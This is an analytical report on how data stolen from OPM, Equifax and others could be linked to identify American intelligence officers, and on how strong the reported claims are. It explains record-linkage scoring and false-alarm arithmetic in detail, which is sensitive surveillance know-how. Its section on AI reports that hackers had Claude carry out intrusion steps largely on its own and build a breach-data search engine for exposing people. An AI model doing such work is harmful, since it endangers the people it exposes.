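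His phrase "can feed" describes a possible use, and he was speaking about several thefts together. He gave no example of a targeting package built from Equifax data, and the indictment does not mention intelligence targeting. The spying theory therefore has the backing of a named official with access to the investigation, but his own prosecutors did not set out to prove it.

The indictment does charge the officers with stealing trade secrets. Equifax had spent decades compiling its data and designing databases to hold it, and a Chinese company that wanted to build a credit bureau might have found both useful. The theft may therefore have had a commercial motive, either instead of spying or alongside it. But the indictment names only China and the PLA as intended beneficiaries, not any company. It also treats the compiled personal data as one of the trade secrets, so the charge would also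 fit an intelligence service that wanted the data for its own purposes. A simpler explanation for the copying of the database designs is that the intruders had to understand how Equifax stored its records before they could extract them.

American policy may also have influenced the choice of charges. Barr said that the United States does not normally prosecute foreign soldiers or intelligence officers for what they do abroad, because it regards traditional spying as outside domestic criminal law. It makes exceptions, including for hackers who steal intellectual property for their country's businesses. He argued that the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data should be another exception. Current and former officials told Fortune that the case was meant to set a red line for China. An economic espionage charge helped present the theft as something other than ordinary spying, so it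 is weak evidence that the intruders had a commercial purpose.

The choice of Equifax is weaker evidence of the attackers' aims than the choice of OPM. Tim Mackey, a consultant at Synopsys's Cyber Security Research Centre, told Computer Weekly that the attackers probably had other targets and that Equifax's insecure systems had made it an easy one. Attackers also used the Struts flaw against other organisations, including US government agencies. The intruders might have been trying every vulnerable server they could find, and reached Equifax without setting out to collect credit data. Still, they stayed for nearly eleven weeks and kept extracting records, so they evidently wanted what they had found.

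In the queries described in the indictment, the hackers searched for Social Security numbers, names and addresses in bulk, never for a particular person. An intelligence service could use such a collection as a reference file for combining other stolen records, but identity thieves would have wanted the same fields.

### Why the data did not appear for sale

However, a gang would normally sell at least some of the records. In February 2019, 17 months after Equifax disclosed the breach, the television network CNBC reported that the data had not appeared on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen records. The people it interviewed, who search those markets professionally, increasingly suspected a foreign government. Threatpost, a security news site, then asked other specialists for their views.

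Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a database of breached accounts, thought state involvement explained a lot. He said such hackers are not looking for "a few bitcoin" and that he would not be surprised if the data never surfaced. Terry Ray of the security company Imperva also thought a state was probably behind the attack. He suggested that state hackers attack civilian data largely to sow discord. That motive does not fit well with keeping the stolen records hidden, since publishing them would have caused far more alarm.

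The lack of any known sale of the Equifax data counts against the most ordinary criminal explanation, that thieves stole it to sell in bulk. Such thieves have a reason to sell Social Security numbers quickly, before victims freeze their credit files. So many people were looking for the data that they would probably have noticed a large open sale.

The lack of a known sale of the data is weaker evidence of a state's involvement than the 2020 indictment, because the indictment relies on traces of what the intruders did. Joseph Carson of the security company Thycotic told Threatpost that the thieves might be abusing the data themselves, or might have sold it privately to a government. Chris Morales of Vectra, another security company, suggested that they might be afraid a sale would lead investigators to them, or might have hoped to reach banks connected to Equifax and failed. Fraud with the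 stolen details would be hard to trace back to Equifax, because many of the same Americans had lost the same details in other breaches.

The absence of a sale also doesn't show whether or how a government has used the data. Criminal markets would look the same whether a spy service consulted the files every day or never opened them. Morales noted that intelligence services often want information on only a small subset of the people in a large database. Looking up a few hundred officials would leave nothing for the monitors of criminal markets to find.

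Tri States Public Radio's *Chinese Hackers Charged In Alleged Cyber-Theft Of 145 Million Americans' Data* (2020) reports that Bowdich said on the day of the charges that the FBI had no indication the data had been used. He also said that day that the investigation was not over. No public account of the case, including the indictment, connects Equifax data with an approach to a particular American or with the exposure of a particular intelligence officer.

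## How separate stolen files are combined to single out a person

The same person may appear in OPM's files as a clearance applicant and in Equifax's as a borrower, though neither file refers to the other. Hospitals, banks and census offices use record linkage every day to identify records like these that describe the same person.

### Deciding that two records match

Social Security numbers make the OPM background records and the Equifax data easy to combine, because both include them and the government issues each number to only one person. Anyone holding both sets could join them with a single database command that matches rows by number. Typing errors would cause a few missed or wrong matches, and comparing birth dates would catch most of the wrong ones.

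Airline and hotel records usually lack Social Security numbers, so an analyst has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and decide how strongly each match suggests that two records belong to the same person. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks mistype. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

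If the field agrees, the analyst adds log2(*m*/*u*) points to the pair's score. If it disagrees, the analyst adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative. Each point doubles the odds that the records match. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
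| Birth date | 0.95 | 1 in 25,550 | +14.6 | −4.3 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 1 in 30,000 | +14.6 | −2.3 |
| Social Security number | 0.98 | 1 in 10 billion | +33.2 | −5.6 |

The larger the file, the higher the score needed to identify someone. If exactly one record among 145 million belongs to the person, the odds against a record picked at random are about 145 million to one, and it takes 27 points to make them even. Agreement on sex, birth date and postcode gives about 30 points, or odds of eight to one in favour of a match. The Social Security number alone gives 33 points, or odds of about 68 to one, because two people's numbers coincide only through error or fraud.

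The analyst then sets two cut-offs. Software links the pairs that score above the upper one and discards those below the lower one, and a person checks the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, their rule leaves the fewest pairs for a person to check. But adding up the points is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently. A father and son who share a first name, surname and address agree on all three fields because they are family, so the method would overrate them as a match.

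### How few people share three ordinary facts

Suppose 145 million people are spread evenly over 25,550 birth dates (seventy years, ignoring leap days), 30,000 postcodes and two sexes. With about 1.5 billion possible combinations, each person would share all three facts with an average of 0.09 others. About 91 percent of people would share them with nobody else in the file.

Real populations are less evenly spread. An even spread puts about 4,800 people in each postcode, but in a postcode of 60,000 the expected number of chance matches rises from 0.09 to 1.2. If a postcode has 10,000 students born within the same five years, each would share a birth date and sex with almost three others on average. Large military bases also concentrate young adults, so postcode, birth date and sex are less likely to single out some of the people a spy service would want to find.

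A name is usually enough to match records in different files to the same person, but it is less reliable for some families. The same Chinese surname can be spelled Zhang, Chang or Cheung in English, and clerks sometimes swap the surname and given name. Simple matching software would therefore miss more true matches among Chinese Americans, who are more likely than most applicants to have relatives in China.

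Addresses also go out of date. The clearance form's long list of past addresses is unusually helpful here, because a hotel booking or insurance record that gives a home the person left years ago could still match.

### What other thefts would add

Barr had linked the Equifax theft to those from the insurer Anthem and the hotel group Marriott, whose files would add other details. Insurers' records generally include a customer's employer and dependants. A hotel chain's records show which nights a guest spent in which city, and often include the passport numbers of guests from abroad. The clearance form also asks for a passport number, so a hotel record that included one would be nearly as easy to match to a clearance file as a credit record.

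Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, by the journalist Zach Dorfman, describes a wider collection of data. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, told Dorfman that China's cyberattacks had "vacuumed up the personal data of much of the American population", including data on health, finances and travel. Two unnamed former CIA officials recalled that by about 2010 China's security services were using databases of flights and passenger lists for spying. Other former officials said Chinese intelligence had stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport.

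Biometric data can link records without a name. If the Bangkok data included fingerprints, China could compare them with the fingerprints stolen from OPM, but the article does not specify the kind of biometric data.

Flight lists and hotel bookings also show where people were on particular days, which OPM's files mostly do not. An analyst could look for an American whose trips repeatedly coincided with those of a Chinese official under suspicion. One shared visit means very little, since thousands of people pass through a large city every day, but several in different cities would be hard to explain as coincidence.

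### When a record is missing

To find undercover officers among an embassy's staff, an analyst looks for people who don't match the stolen OPM records, whereas linkage usually aims to find matches. The embassy itself gives the host government the names to check. If the matching software misses 5 percent of the genuine diplomats, 15 of the 300 at a large embassy would wrongly come under suspicion, perhaps because they married and changed their names or because somebody mistyped a birth date. Anyone who joined the government after OPM expelled the intruders in April 2015 is also missing from the records, so the method becomes less useful every year. By 2026 it would throw suspicion on a large part of the younger staff at any embassy.

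Knake expected the CIA to have guarded against this trick already. If its officers do have the records a diplomat should have, the analyst must look at the details. According to Dorfman's sources, US officials concluded that Russian intelligence had identified CIA staff in Moscow, probably from a difference between their pay and that of real State Department employees. Officials also told Foreign Policy that OPM data, combined with travel records, probably gave China clues such as unusual behaviour or career milestones. A cover story that satisfies a visa clerk might still look unusual when compared with thousands of genuine diplomatic careers. But these comparisons are statistical, and some genuine diplomats also have unusual careers.

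### The false alarms

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people work at a country's embassies and 500 of them are intelligence officers. An analyst finds a sign, such as a missing record, that is shared by 80 percent of the officers and 5 percent of the genuine diplomats. The sign picks out 400 officers and 475 of the 9,500 diplomats. More than half of the suspects are innocent, even with a 5 percent error rate, because there are nineteen diplomats for every officer.

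If the analyst adds a second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first, 320 officers and about 24 diplomats show both. The analyst has now missed 180 officers, but 93 percent of the remaining suspects are officers.

The scoring used for linkage explains the jump. Each sign adds log2(0.80/0.05), or exactly 4 points, and the starting odds of nineteen to one against subtract about 4.2, so one sign leaves the odds just short of even and a second raises them well above even.

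Independence here means that a diplomat who shows one sign by accident is no more likely than any other diplomat to show the second. That is often untrue. For example, a diplomat who joined the State Department in 2016 has no OPM record from before the theft and few earlier postings for an analyst to find. She shows both signs simply because she joined recently. If half of the 475 falsely suspected diplomats also show the second sign, about 238 of them remain under suspicion.

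| Signs required | Officers picked out | Diplomats picked out | Share of suspects who are officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| Two, independent | 320 | 24 | 93% |
| Two, with half the false alarms shared | 320 | 238 | 57% |

An analyst can't measure how much the signs overlap from the stolen files alone, because that requires some people whose real jobs are already known. It helps to choose signs that fail for different reasons. A missing personnel record and a pattern of evening walks with no obvious purpose have little in common, so together they are stronger evidence than two oddities in the same database, though somebody has to follow the person to see the walks.

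The problem gets much worse outside embassies. In 2015 Elias Groll reported a scenario from Dmitri Alperovitch, then chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike. An American businessman applies for a Chinese visa, and officials check his name against stolen personnel data to see whether he ever sought a clearance or worked for an intelligence agency. The lookup is easy, but it is a poor test for spies because the stolen background files cover about one person for every 11 or 12 American adults, most of whom are not spies.

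Even a much better test would flag far more innocent travellers than officers at a border. If a million business visitors included 100 officers, the sign that 80 percent of officers show would flag 80 of them and about 50,000 innocent travellers. Requiring two such independent signs would still flag 2,500 innocent travellers, along with 64 officers.

How much this matters depends on what the service does next. Listing 2,500 travellers for a second look at passport control takes little effort. Following each of them around Shanghai for a week would take a very large number of watchers, and trying to recruit the wrong person could reveal whom the service is interested in. Files like OPM's are therefore more useful for choosing whom to watch than for identifying spies.

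### From stealing to sifting

The stolen records are easy to store. At a thousand characters each, 145 million records take up 145 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Clearance forms are also easy to search because their questions are numbered, so software can list everyone who named a sibling in Guangdong without anybody reading a page.

The investigators' notes are harder to search because they are free text in English, and a useful detail might be in a neighbour's remark about someone's drinking. An analyst who reads 30 files a day, 250 days a year, would need roughly 2,900 years to read all 21.5 million. If analysts first used the numbered answers to pick out the most promising 1 percent, one analyst could read those in about 29 years, and a team of 30 could do it in one. These are rough estimates based on assumed reading speeds, but they suggest that the argument that China could not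 process the data depends mainly on how well its analysts could narrow the search.

A former senior NSA official told Dorfman that Chinese intelligence agencies could already steal large datasets, and that between about 2010 and 2012 they also became able to sift them quickly for useful information. The official added that US observers began to see intelligence facilities in China located beside centres for language work and data processing.

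If the dates are right, China had this ability before X2 copied the background files in 2014. But the claim rests on one unnamed person, and the buildings are weak support for it, because an agency that intercepts foreign phone calls would need translators and computers nearby anyway. According to Dorfman, China made the change because it had discovered that the CIA had recruited agents throughout its government, and it wanted to find the Americans who ran them. This motive makes the investment plausible but doesn't show how well it worked.

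The third article in Dorfman's Foreign Policy series reports growing cooperation between Chinese intelligence and the country's technology giants. Such companies would be valuable because they already do record linkage. A large online retailer, for example, matches phones, payment accounts and delivery addresses for hundreds of millions of customers. The series draws on more than three dozen current and former US officials, many of them unnamed, so this evidence too falls well below the standard of an indictment.

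Even a capable intelligence service can only combine the files it has. Prosecutors blame PLA officers for the Equifax theft, but the MSS would have at least as much use for a list of suspected American spies. Officials have not publicly established which Chinese organisation holds the OPM files, or whether the PLA passed the Equifax data to anyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes Chinese state hacking groups that share tools, intelligence and even ways into a victim's network. Such sharing makes a transfer between the PLA and the MSS more plausible. But the agencies these hackers work for may still guard their best files from each other, as agencies in many countries do.

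### What AI changes

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read free text, translate it and pull out names and dates, which is much of the work that used to need analysts. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described hackers who had the company's model, Claude, carry out most steps of their break-ins largely on its own, including analysing data. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that such systems can sort stolen material and pick out the valuable parts, so a thief needs less time and fewer staff to make sense of it.

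Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a China-linked espionage group called BASIN CASTLE used language models for tasks ranging from researching targets to solving problems during an intrusion, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Google's analysts also found a dashboard that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets in real time, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Nobody has publicly tied the dashboard to a state, and checking whether a stolen key still works is much simpler than judging whether a person is a spy.

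Chinese and North Korean hackers are using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). That information could be emails, source code or passwords as easily as personal records, so this does not show that anyone has run a model over the OPM files. The report's most widely reported finding, a system that found and exploited software flaws with no human involved, concerns how hackers break in and has little bearing on what they do with the data afterwards.

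Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the best public examples of AI combining personal files. In the clearest one, which involved no government, a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to build a search engine for exposing members of a political movement. The activist loaded it with tens of millions of rows from old breaches and new thefts, roughly the scale of the OPM theft. To link the records, the software put national identity numbers and phone numbers into a standard format, cross-referenced the files and ranked the results, so that a user could look up a person by name.

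A second group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also broke into companies that run hotel wireless networks, then combined guest details from the hotels' systems with data from the guests' devices to choose further targets, especially people connected with Ukraine.

In two Chinese cases in the same report, operators used Claude to make up for the shortage of analysts and translators. One compiled files on religious figures across Asia from sources in several languages, work that Anthropic says once took many teams. The other, who knew no Arabic, processed messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and matched people's identities across platforms to find Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this second operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.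 The material in both cases came mostly from websites and chat groups, but a model can process stolen interview notes just as easily. Anthropic based these attributions on what it could see of its own users, and no court has tested them.

AI has removed much of the work of reading and translating, but it has done less to reduce false alarms. A model that wrongly marked 1 percent of OPM's 21.5 million background files as promising would produce about 215,000 bad leads, and somebody would have to check them or accept the mistakes. A model could do some of that checking by comparing more files, but like a human analyst, it would be relying on files that aren't independent of each other. In the operations that Anthropic examined, people still did much of the work of choosing targets and reviewing results.

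These tools did not exist when China is supposed to have learned to sift stolen data, so they are no evidence of what it could do in 2012. They matter now because the files still exist. Interview notes that took too much work to read in 2015 may take little work today, and a spy service would not need an American company's model to read them. Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can run on their own computers, and Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told Infosecurity Magazine that these run "well beyond anyone's oversight". Google and Anthropic can catch hackers who use their services, but neither would see an analyst in Beijing feeding old clearance files to a model on a private server.

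## Reported uses against American intelligence officers

The Los Angeles Times published *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015) on 31 August 2015, less than two months after OPM announced the loss of the background files. Bennett and Hennigan reported that foreign spy services, above all in China and Russia, were already cross-indexing hacked American databases to find intelligence officers and the people who help them.

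Evanina, the counterintelligence chief, speaking under his own name, answered "Absolutely" when asked whether adversaries had used hacked data against American operatives. He gave no example, and the Washington Examiner's *Russia, China 'aggressively' identifying U.S. operatives* (2015) reported that the details were classified. The question covered hacked data in general and every adversary, so his answer does not establish that China had used the OPM files.

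Unnamed officials told the reporters that US intelligence had seen evidence that the MSS was combining OPM's clearance files with medical data from Anthem and passenger records from United Airlines. If that is right, the MSS had the OPM files by the summer of 2015. The officials did not describe the evidence, which could have been anything from an overheard remark to a view of the database.

Two unnamed officials also said that this kind of cross-indexing had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover officers abroad. Bennett told PBS News Hour that evening that the members had ordinary day jobs, helped the intelligence agencies now and then, and held security clearances. Such people may be easier to find in OPM's records than CIA officers, because they may have clearance files there, while an officer may show up only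 as a gap in the files. But many engineers hold clearances for routine defence work, so an analyst would still need travel records or another clue to pick out the helpers.

It is unclear what "compromised" meant. Bennett said officials had evidence that China was using the information, but "we don't know exactly how". He did not report that anyone had followed, approached or arrested a member of the network. The officials may have meant only that China now held the members' names, which would be reason enough to stop sending them abroad.

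*Did China and Russia Really Need Our Help Targeting Spook Techies?* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, identified the helper network as the only real news in the story and doubted that its exposure depended on the OPM data. The post cited John Reidy, a contractor who seems to have reported the hacking of a CIA reporting system as early as 2007. A foreign service with that access could have learned about the helpers years before anyone copied a clearance file. Ten days after the article, Evanina's superior, Clapper, told a House panel that there was no sign so far of "nefarious" use of the OPM data, according to DW's *After cyber-hack, US fears for spies' security* (2015).

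### The officers in Beijing

On 29 September 2015 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had pulled a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing because of the OPM theft. HeraldNet's reprint, *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, cites unnamed current and former officials, who called the withdrawal a precaution and feared that China would compare the embassy's staff with OPM's State Department records. CNN's *Data breach causes U.S. to pull spies from China* (2015) reports that a US official said the same day that the United States was pulling spies from China. This official may have been one of the Post's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

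Clapper testified to the Senate the same day. He said the agencies did not know exactly whose records the thieves had taken, which would have given the CIA a reason to assume its people in Beijing had been exposed. But on how the records might be used, he said only that foreign agencies "could" target people, their relatives and their neighbours for extortion or recruitment, according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2015).

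Five weeks later Clapper denied the withdrawal. When an interviewer at a conference asked whether the CIA had removed officers from Beijing, he replied "No" and added "Don't believe everything you read in the media", according to The Hill's *Intelligence head*. The Washington Post's *U.S. intelligence head* (2015) reported his denial of the Post's own story and said he did not elaborate. The CIA declined to comment both times.

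The reported withdrawal remains disputed. A named official's flat denial normally outweighs anonymous claims, but Clapper had a reason to deny the story even if it was true, because confirming it would have invited China to list every "diplomat" who had left the embassy early that autumn. His answer would also have been literally true if the CIA had cancelled future postings and left its current officers in place. Even if the withdrawal happened, it shows only what the CIA feared, since the anonymous officials never said that China had identified any of the officers.

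### Followed from the airport

Dorfman's December 2020 investigation for Foreign Policy cites three former American officials who said that, from around 2013, Chinese intelligence quickly identified undercover CIA officers who flew to Africa and Europe for sensitive work. Sometimes Chinese operatives began following an officer right after the officer cleared passport control. In some cases the surveillance was so obvious that US officials wondered whether China wanted the CIA to notice. In others the Americans detected it only with technical equipment.

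China had good reason to look for CIA officers in those places. The CIA found it safer to meet or recruit Chinese sources abroad than in Beijing, and one former official said that a map of China's overseas infrastructure projects would also show where the CIA was active. Chinese security staff in a place like Djibouti would probably have watched arriving Americans even without stolen files.

The officials could see the surveillance but not how China chose whom to follow, and Dorfman writes that they lacked a "smoking gun". They concluded that China was probably using stolen data, which one of them called "a big-data problem". The cases were spread over two continents, which gives that conclusion some support, since a single traitor would rarely know the travel plans of officers in so many countries.

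The three officials did not say how many officers China identified or how many others travelled unnoticed. The CIA would also mainly notice surveillance of its own people. If Chinese watchers followed twenty American businessmen for every real officer, the CIA might see only the successes and think the method far more accurate than it was.

Dorfman's other cases have fewer witnesses. A former counterintelligence executive told him that in 2012 Chinese and Russian operatives approached the spouses of a few US officials whose sensitive jobs should have been hard to discover. In one case, Chinese operatives tried to harass and entrap an official's wife while she was on a school trip to China with her children. The executive said that a foreign intelligence service usually works out who a visitor is towards the end of a trip, but that these operatives were ready when she arrived. That suggests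 they had prepared, perhaps using only a visa application and a list of known officials.

US officials also noticed more Chinese attempts to recruit Chinese American translators who worked for US intelligence agencies and were visiting family in China. The officials "wondered" whether OPM data lay behind the increase. The clearance form's list of relatives abroad would have helped with such recruitment. But the translators could also have been identified through their visa applications, or through relatives or neighbours they had told about their work.

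Officials also thought the pay comparison that apparently exposed CIA staff in Moscow might have used OPM data that China had given Russia. Nobody told Dorfman they had seen such a transfer, and Russia had its own sources. According to Bennett and Hennigan, hackers linked to the Kremlin spent several months in the State Department's unclassified email system in late 2014. That system could plausibly have held messages about staff and pay.

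### The dates

Most of these exposures happened too early for the stolen OPM files to have caused them. Intruders began copying the files only in July 2014, so the theft cannot explain why somebody followed a CIA officer in 2013 or approached a spouse in 2012.

One possible answer is an earlier theft that nobody detected. Intruders had reached OPM's network by July 2012, and because logs are missing, such a theft can't be ruled out. The same former counterintelligence executive told Dorfman that US intelligence officials already knew of an OPM hack in 2012, though Dorfman says the date of the compromise is unclear.

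If the executive is right, some intelligence officials knew about the intrusion for well over a year before US-CERT warned OPM in March 2014. That is possible, particularly if they learned of it from a secret source they wanted to protect. But the executive also dates the approaches to spouses to 2012, so the case for linking those approaches to the OPM intrusion depends on one person's memory of both events. Yahoo News' *'Shattered'* (2019) had dated the start of the intrusion to spring 2014.

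The intruders' behaviour in the spring of 2014 is also evidence against an early theft of the whole collection. They were still copying manuals for the background investigation systems and recording database administrators' keystrokes, which they would have had less need to do if they already had the files. However, they might have wanted a newer copy, or the two groups of hackers might have worked for agencies that did not share data. A smaller early theft is more plausible. Nextgov reports that the intruders took some contractors' names and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers along with the manuals, but such a list would not have identified CIA officers in Europe.

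China may instead have used other data. Most of the thefts that officials usually mention alongside OPM also came too late. Bennett and Hennigan date the Anthem theft to January 2015 and the United theft to May 2015, and the Equifax theft came in 2017. The flight and passenger databases that China's security services reportedly had by about 2010 are early enough, and they fit the events better. To follow someone from passport control, a watcher needs to know the person's flight or get an alert from the border desk, and a clearance file provides neither. The OPM files could at most have helped China decide which passengers to watch.

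The former officials may also have merged separate events in memory. They were speaking around seven years later, after the OPM theft had become the best-known explanation for almost any loss. But they say the pattern began "around 2013", and Dorfman does not say when it ended. If the surveillance continued into 2015 and beyond, China could have started with travel records and added the OPM files once it had them. The former officials would then be right that China used stolen data, although the OPM files would explain only the later cases.

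### Other ways to lose an officer's cover

From late 2010, Chinese authorities spent about two years dismantling the CIA's network of agents, the people inside China who secretly worked for it. The OPM theft played no part in this. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents*, also by Dorfman, draws on five current and former intelligence officials, who mainly blamed the internet-based system that officers and agents used to exchange messages.

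The CIA gave new agents a temporary version of the system, so that a double agent could not betray the main one. The two were supposed to be separate, but a technical error connected them. When the FBI and the NSA tested the temporary system, they found that experts with access to it could get into the main one. One former official said some digital links led back to the CIA's website. The CIA had brought the system from war zones in the Middle East, where opponents watched internet traffic less closely than China does.

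Iran had also found the weakness. After discovering one of the CIA's disguised websites, Iranian intelligence searched Google for the same technical markers and found others, according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018). Axios said it was unclear whether Iran and China had worked together, but Dorfman later wrote that Iran had probably told China about the flaw. *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022), by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, supports the basic account with technical evidence, including one of the easily identified websites.

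The compromise of the CIA's communications system is a serious alternative explanation for the exposures in Africa and Europe. The CIA used the system around the world, and Citizen Lab repeats press reports that the compromise let Iran and China track espionage outside their own borders. The timing also fits. *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran* (Dorfman and McLaughlin, 2018) describes hundreds of CIA officers scrambling to contain the damage in 2013, the same year other officials began to notice Chinese watchers at airports. China could have read a message arranging a meeting and then waited for the officer. This explains surveillance at a meeting place better than surveillance at passport control, because an agent would not need to be told which flight the officer was taking.

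The arrests in China could also have exposed CIA officers directly. Once the MSS knew that someone was an agent, it could follow that person to meetings and see who else came. An officer photographed in Beijing in 2011, for example, would be recognisable in Nairobi in 2013, even under a different name.

A traitor could have done similar damage. Prosecutors charged Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, with conspiracy to commit espionage in May 2018, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Court documents suggest he was in touch with the MSS until at least 2011 and was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars by it. In The Brush Pass' *On Agent Compromise in the Field*, Dorfman recalls that many of his sources insisted Lee could not have caused losses on the scale seen in China, if he caused any. One reason for doubt is that the CIA keeps its agents' names from most of its staff. That argument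 is much weaker for exposed officers, because a man who had worked at the CIA for years would know many former colleagues by sight.

Investigators from the CIA and the FBI also considered careless tradecraft (the methods officers use to avoid detection). They concluded that a combination of causes had destroyed the network of agents in China. A combination is also plausible for Africa and Europe, but the inquiry concerned lost agents, so its findings do not necessarily apply to officers whom Chinese operatives followed abroad.

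Governments can also catch undercover officers with records they collect at their own borders. In the forum thread *The battle to save America's undercover spies in the digital age*, skybrian quotes the Yahoo News investigation on Singapore, where the authorities had a database that combined flight, customs, hotel and taxi records in real time. By the early 2000s the CIA had stopped some kinds of operation there. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, told NBC News that technology had made false identities almost impossible to maintain, and that incompetence was not the main cause of the CIA's losses. NBC described him as an outlier among his colleagues on how far this dooms traditional spying, though most of them agreed that technology had made such spying much harder. Norman told Dorfman that the OPM theft confirmed threats the CIA already knew about.

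Travel records combined with what China had learned from breaking up the CIA's network fit the earliest airport cases best of these explanations. Both were available by 2013, and a watcher could use them together to work out whom to look for and when to expect them. This is still a guess about events that former officials have described only in outline. Their accounts can differ even on basic facts. Published figures for the agents China killed range from "more than a dozen" to about 30, and some sources gave higher numbers.

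### Official statements and later reporting

Douglas Wise, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2014 to 2016, told Dorfman that fears about what China now knew led to an assessment across all the intelligence agencies, covering OPM and other hacks. He said the agencies had also changed how they screened applicants, in case China used the files to design candidates who would pass. Wise is a named source with direct knowledge, so there is little reason to doubt either claim. But both measures were responses to what China might do, and Dorfman does not report that the assessment identified any particular officer exposed by the files.

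*Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, The Business Standard's reprint of the third article in Dorfman's series, makes the strongest later claim, that Chinese spy agencies order private technology companies to process huge datasets for them, including the OPM files. Evanina said on the record that Chinese companies "play a key role" in making bulk data useful to the intelligence services. The specific claim about OPM comes from unnamed current and former officials. One of them recalled learning that employees at Chinese companies resented the extra work, which suggests that the United States had some information from inside those companies. Alibaba and Baidu, which a senior intelligence official mentioned as examples, did not respond to Dorfman.

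Three current and former senior officials also described an American effort to rebuild the collection of stolen data that China probably holds. Analysts combine the rebuilt files with intelligence about what China wants, then warn the people it seems most likely to target. One official called the results "sickening to your stomach". The work shows what China could learn about someone if it has all the files and has combined them well, but not whether it has done so. The analysts found that even the American copy of the OPM data took a long time to prepare.

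Dorfman's series appeared near the end of the Trump administration, when relations with China were poor, and Gizmodo advised readers at the time to consider this timing. Officials who wanted a harder policy toward China had a motive to describe it as formidable. Others may have preferred to blame clever Chinese data analysis for losses that the CIA's own communication system had caused.

More recent statements mostly repeat that the files are valuable. *Data-Broke* (Wilde, 2025) quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the NSA, calling them a "treasure trove" that would last until the people in them grew old. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in Foreign Policy's *How Chinese Espionage Eroded U.S. Power* (2026) that China had been "setting the stage for being able to exploit that data". In these remarks, both men describe an opportunity for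 China, but neither identifies an officer whom China found in the files.

Newer thefts will make it harder to tell what role, if any, the OPM files played. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* describes how hackers in the Salt Typhoon campaign, whom investigators believe China backed, got into American telephone networks and could then track intelligence officers' movements. Eisenman (2026), in *China Policy Monitor No. 1671*, reports that US investigators linked Chinese state hackers, probably the same group, to a breach of an FBI surveillance network. Wilde adds that anyone can now buy much of this kind of personal and location data from commercial brokers. If Chinese operatives follow an American officer from an airport in 2026, they are more likely to have used phone location data than a 2012 questionnaire from the OPM files.

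### How strong each claim is

None of the claims in this table has gone through a court, and no prosecutor has charged anyone over them.

| Claim | Witnesses | What they reported seeing | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries used hacked data against US operatives (Bennett and Hennigan) | Evanina, named | No example given | Named official; does not single out China or OPM |
| MSS combined OPM, Anthem and United data (Bennett and Hennigan) | Unnamed officials | Evidence they did not describe | Plausible; dates fit |
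| China or Russia compromised a network of technical helpers (Bennett and Hennigan) | Two unnamed officials | No approach or arrest reported | Possible; "compromised" may mean only that names were exposed |
| CIA withdrew officers from Beijing (HeraldNet, CNN) | Unnamed officials; Clapper denied it by name | A precaution | Disputed; would show fear, not use |
| China identified officers arriving in Africa and Europe (Foreign Policy) | Three unnamed former officials | Surveillance, sometimes from passport control | Surveillance credible; known OPM thefts too late for cases before July 2014 |
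| China and Russia approached officials' spouses (Foreign Policy) | One unnamed former official | A few approaches in 2012 | Single witness; link to OPM weak |
| China used OPM data to press translators visiting family (Foreign Policy) | Unnamed officials | More recruitment attempts | Attempts credible; OPM's role a suspicion |
| Russia exposed CIA staff in Moscow with OPM data from China (Foreign Policy) | Unnamed officials | Signs that Russia had identified staff | Exposure credible; transfer from China a guess |
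| Chinese companies processed OPM data for spy agencies (The Business Standard) | Unnamed officials; Evanina on bulk data generally | Data passing between companies and spy agencies | Plausible; shows preparation, not use against a person |

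## How personal information serves recruitment and coercion

The public evidence about recruitment is stronger than the evidence about exposed CIA officers, because American courts have tested it in several cases. In one, an MSS officer had a student in Chicago buy personal records on scientists the officer might recruit. Prosecutors have not publicly linked any of these cases to the files stolen from OPM or Equifax.

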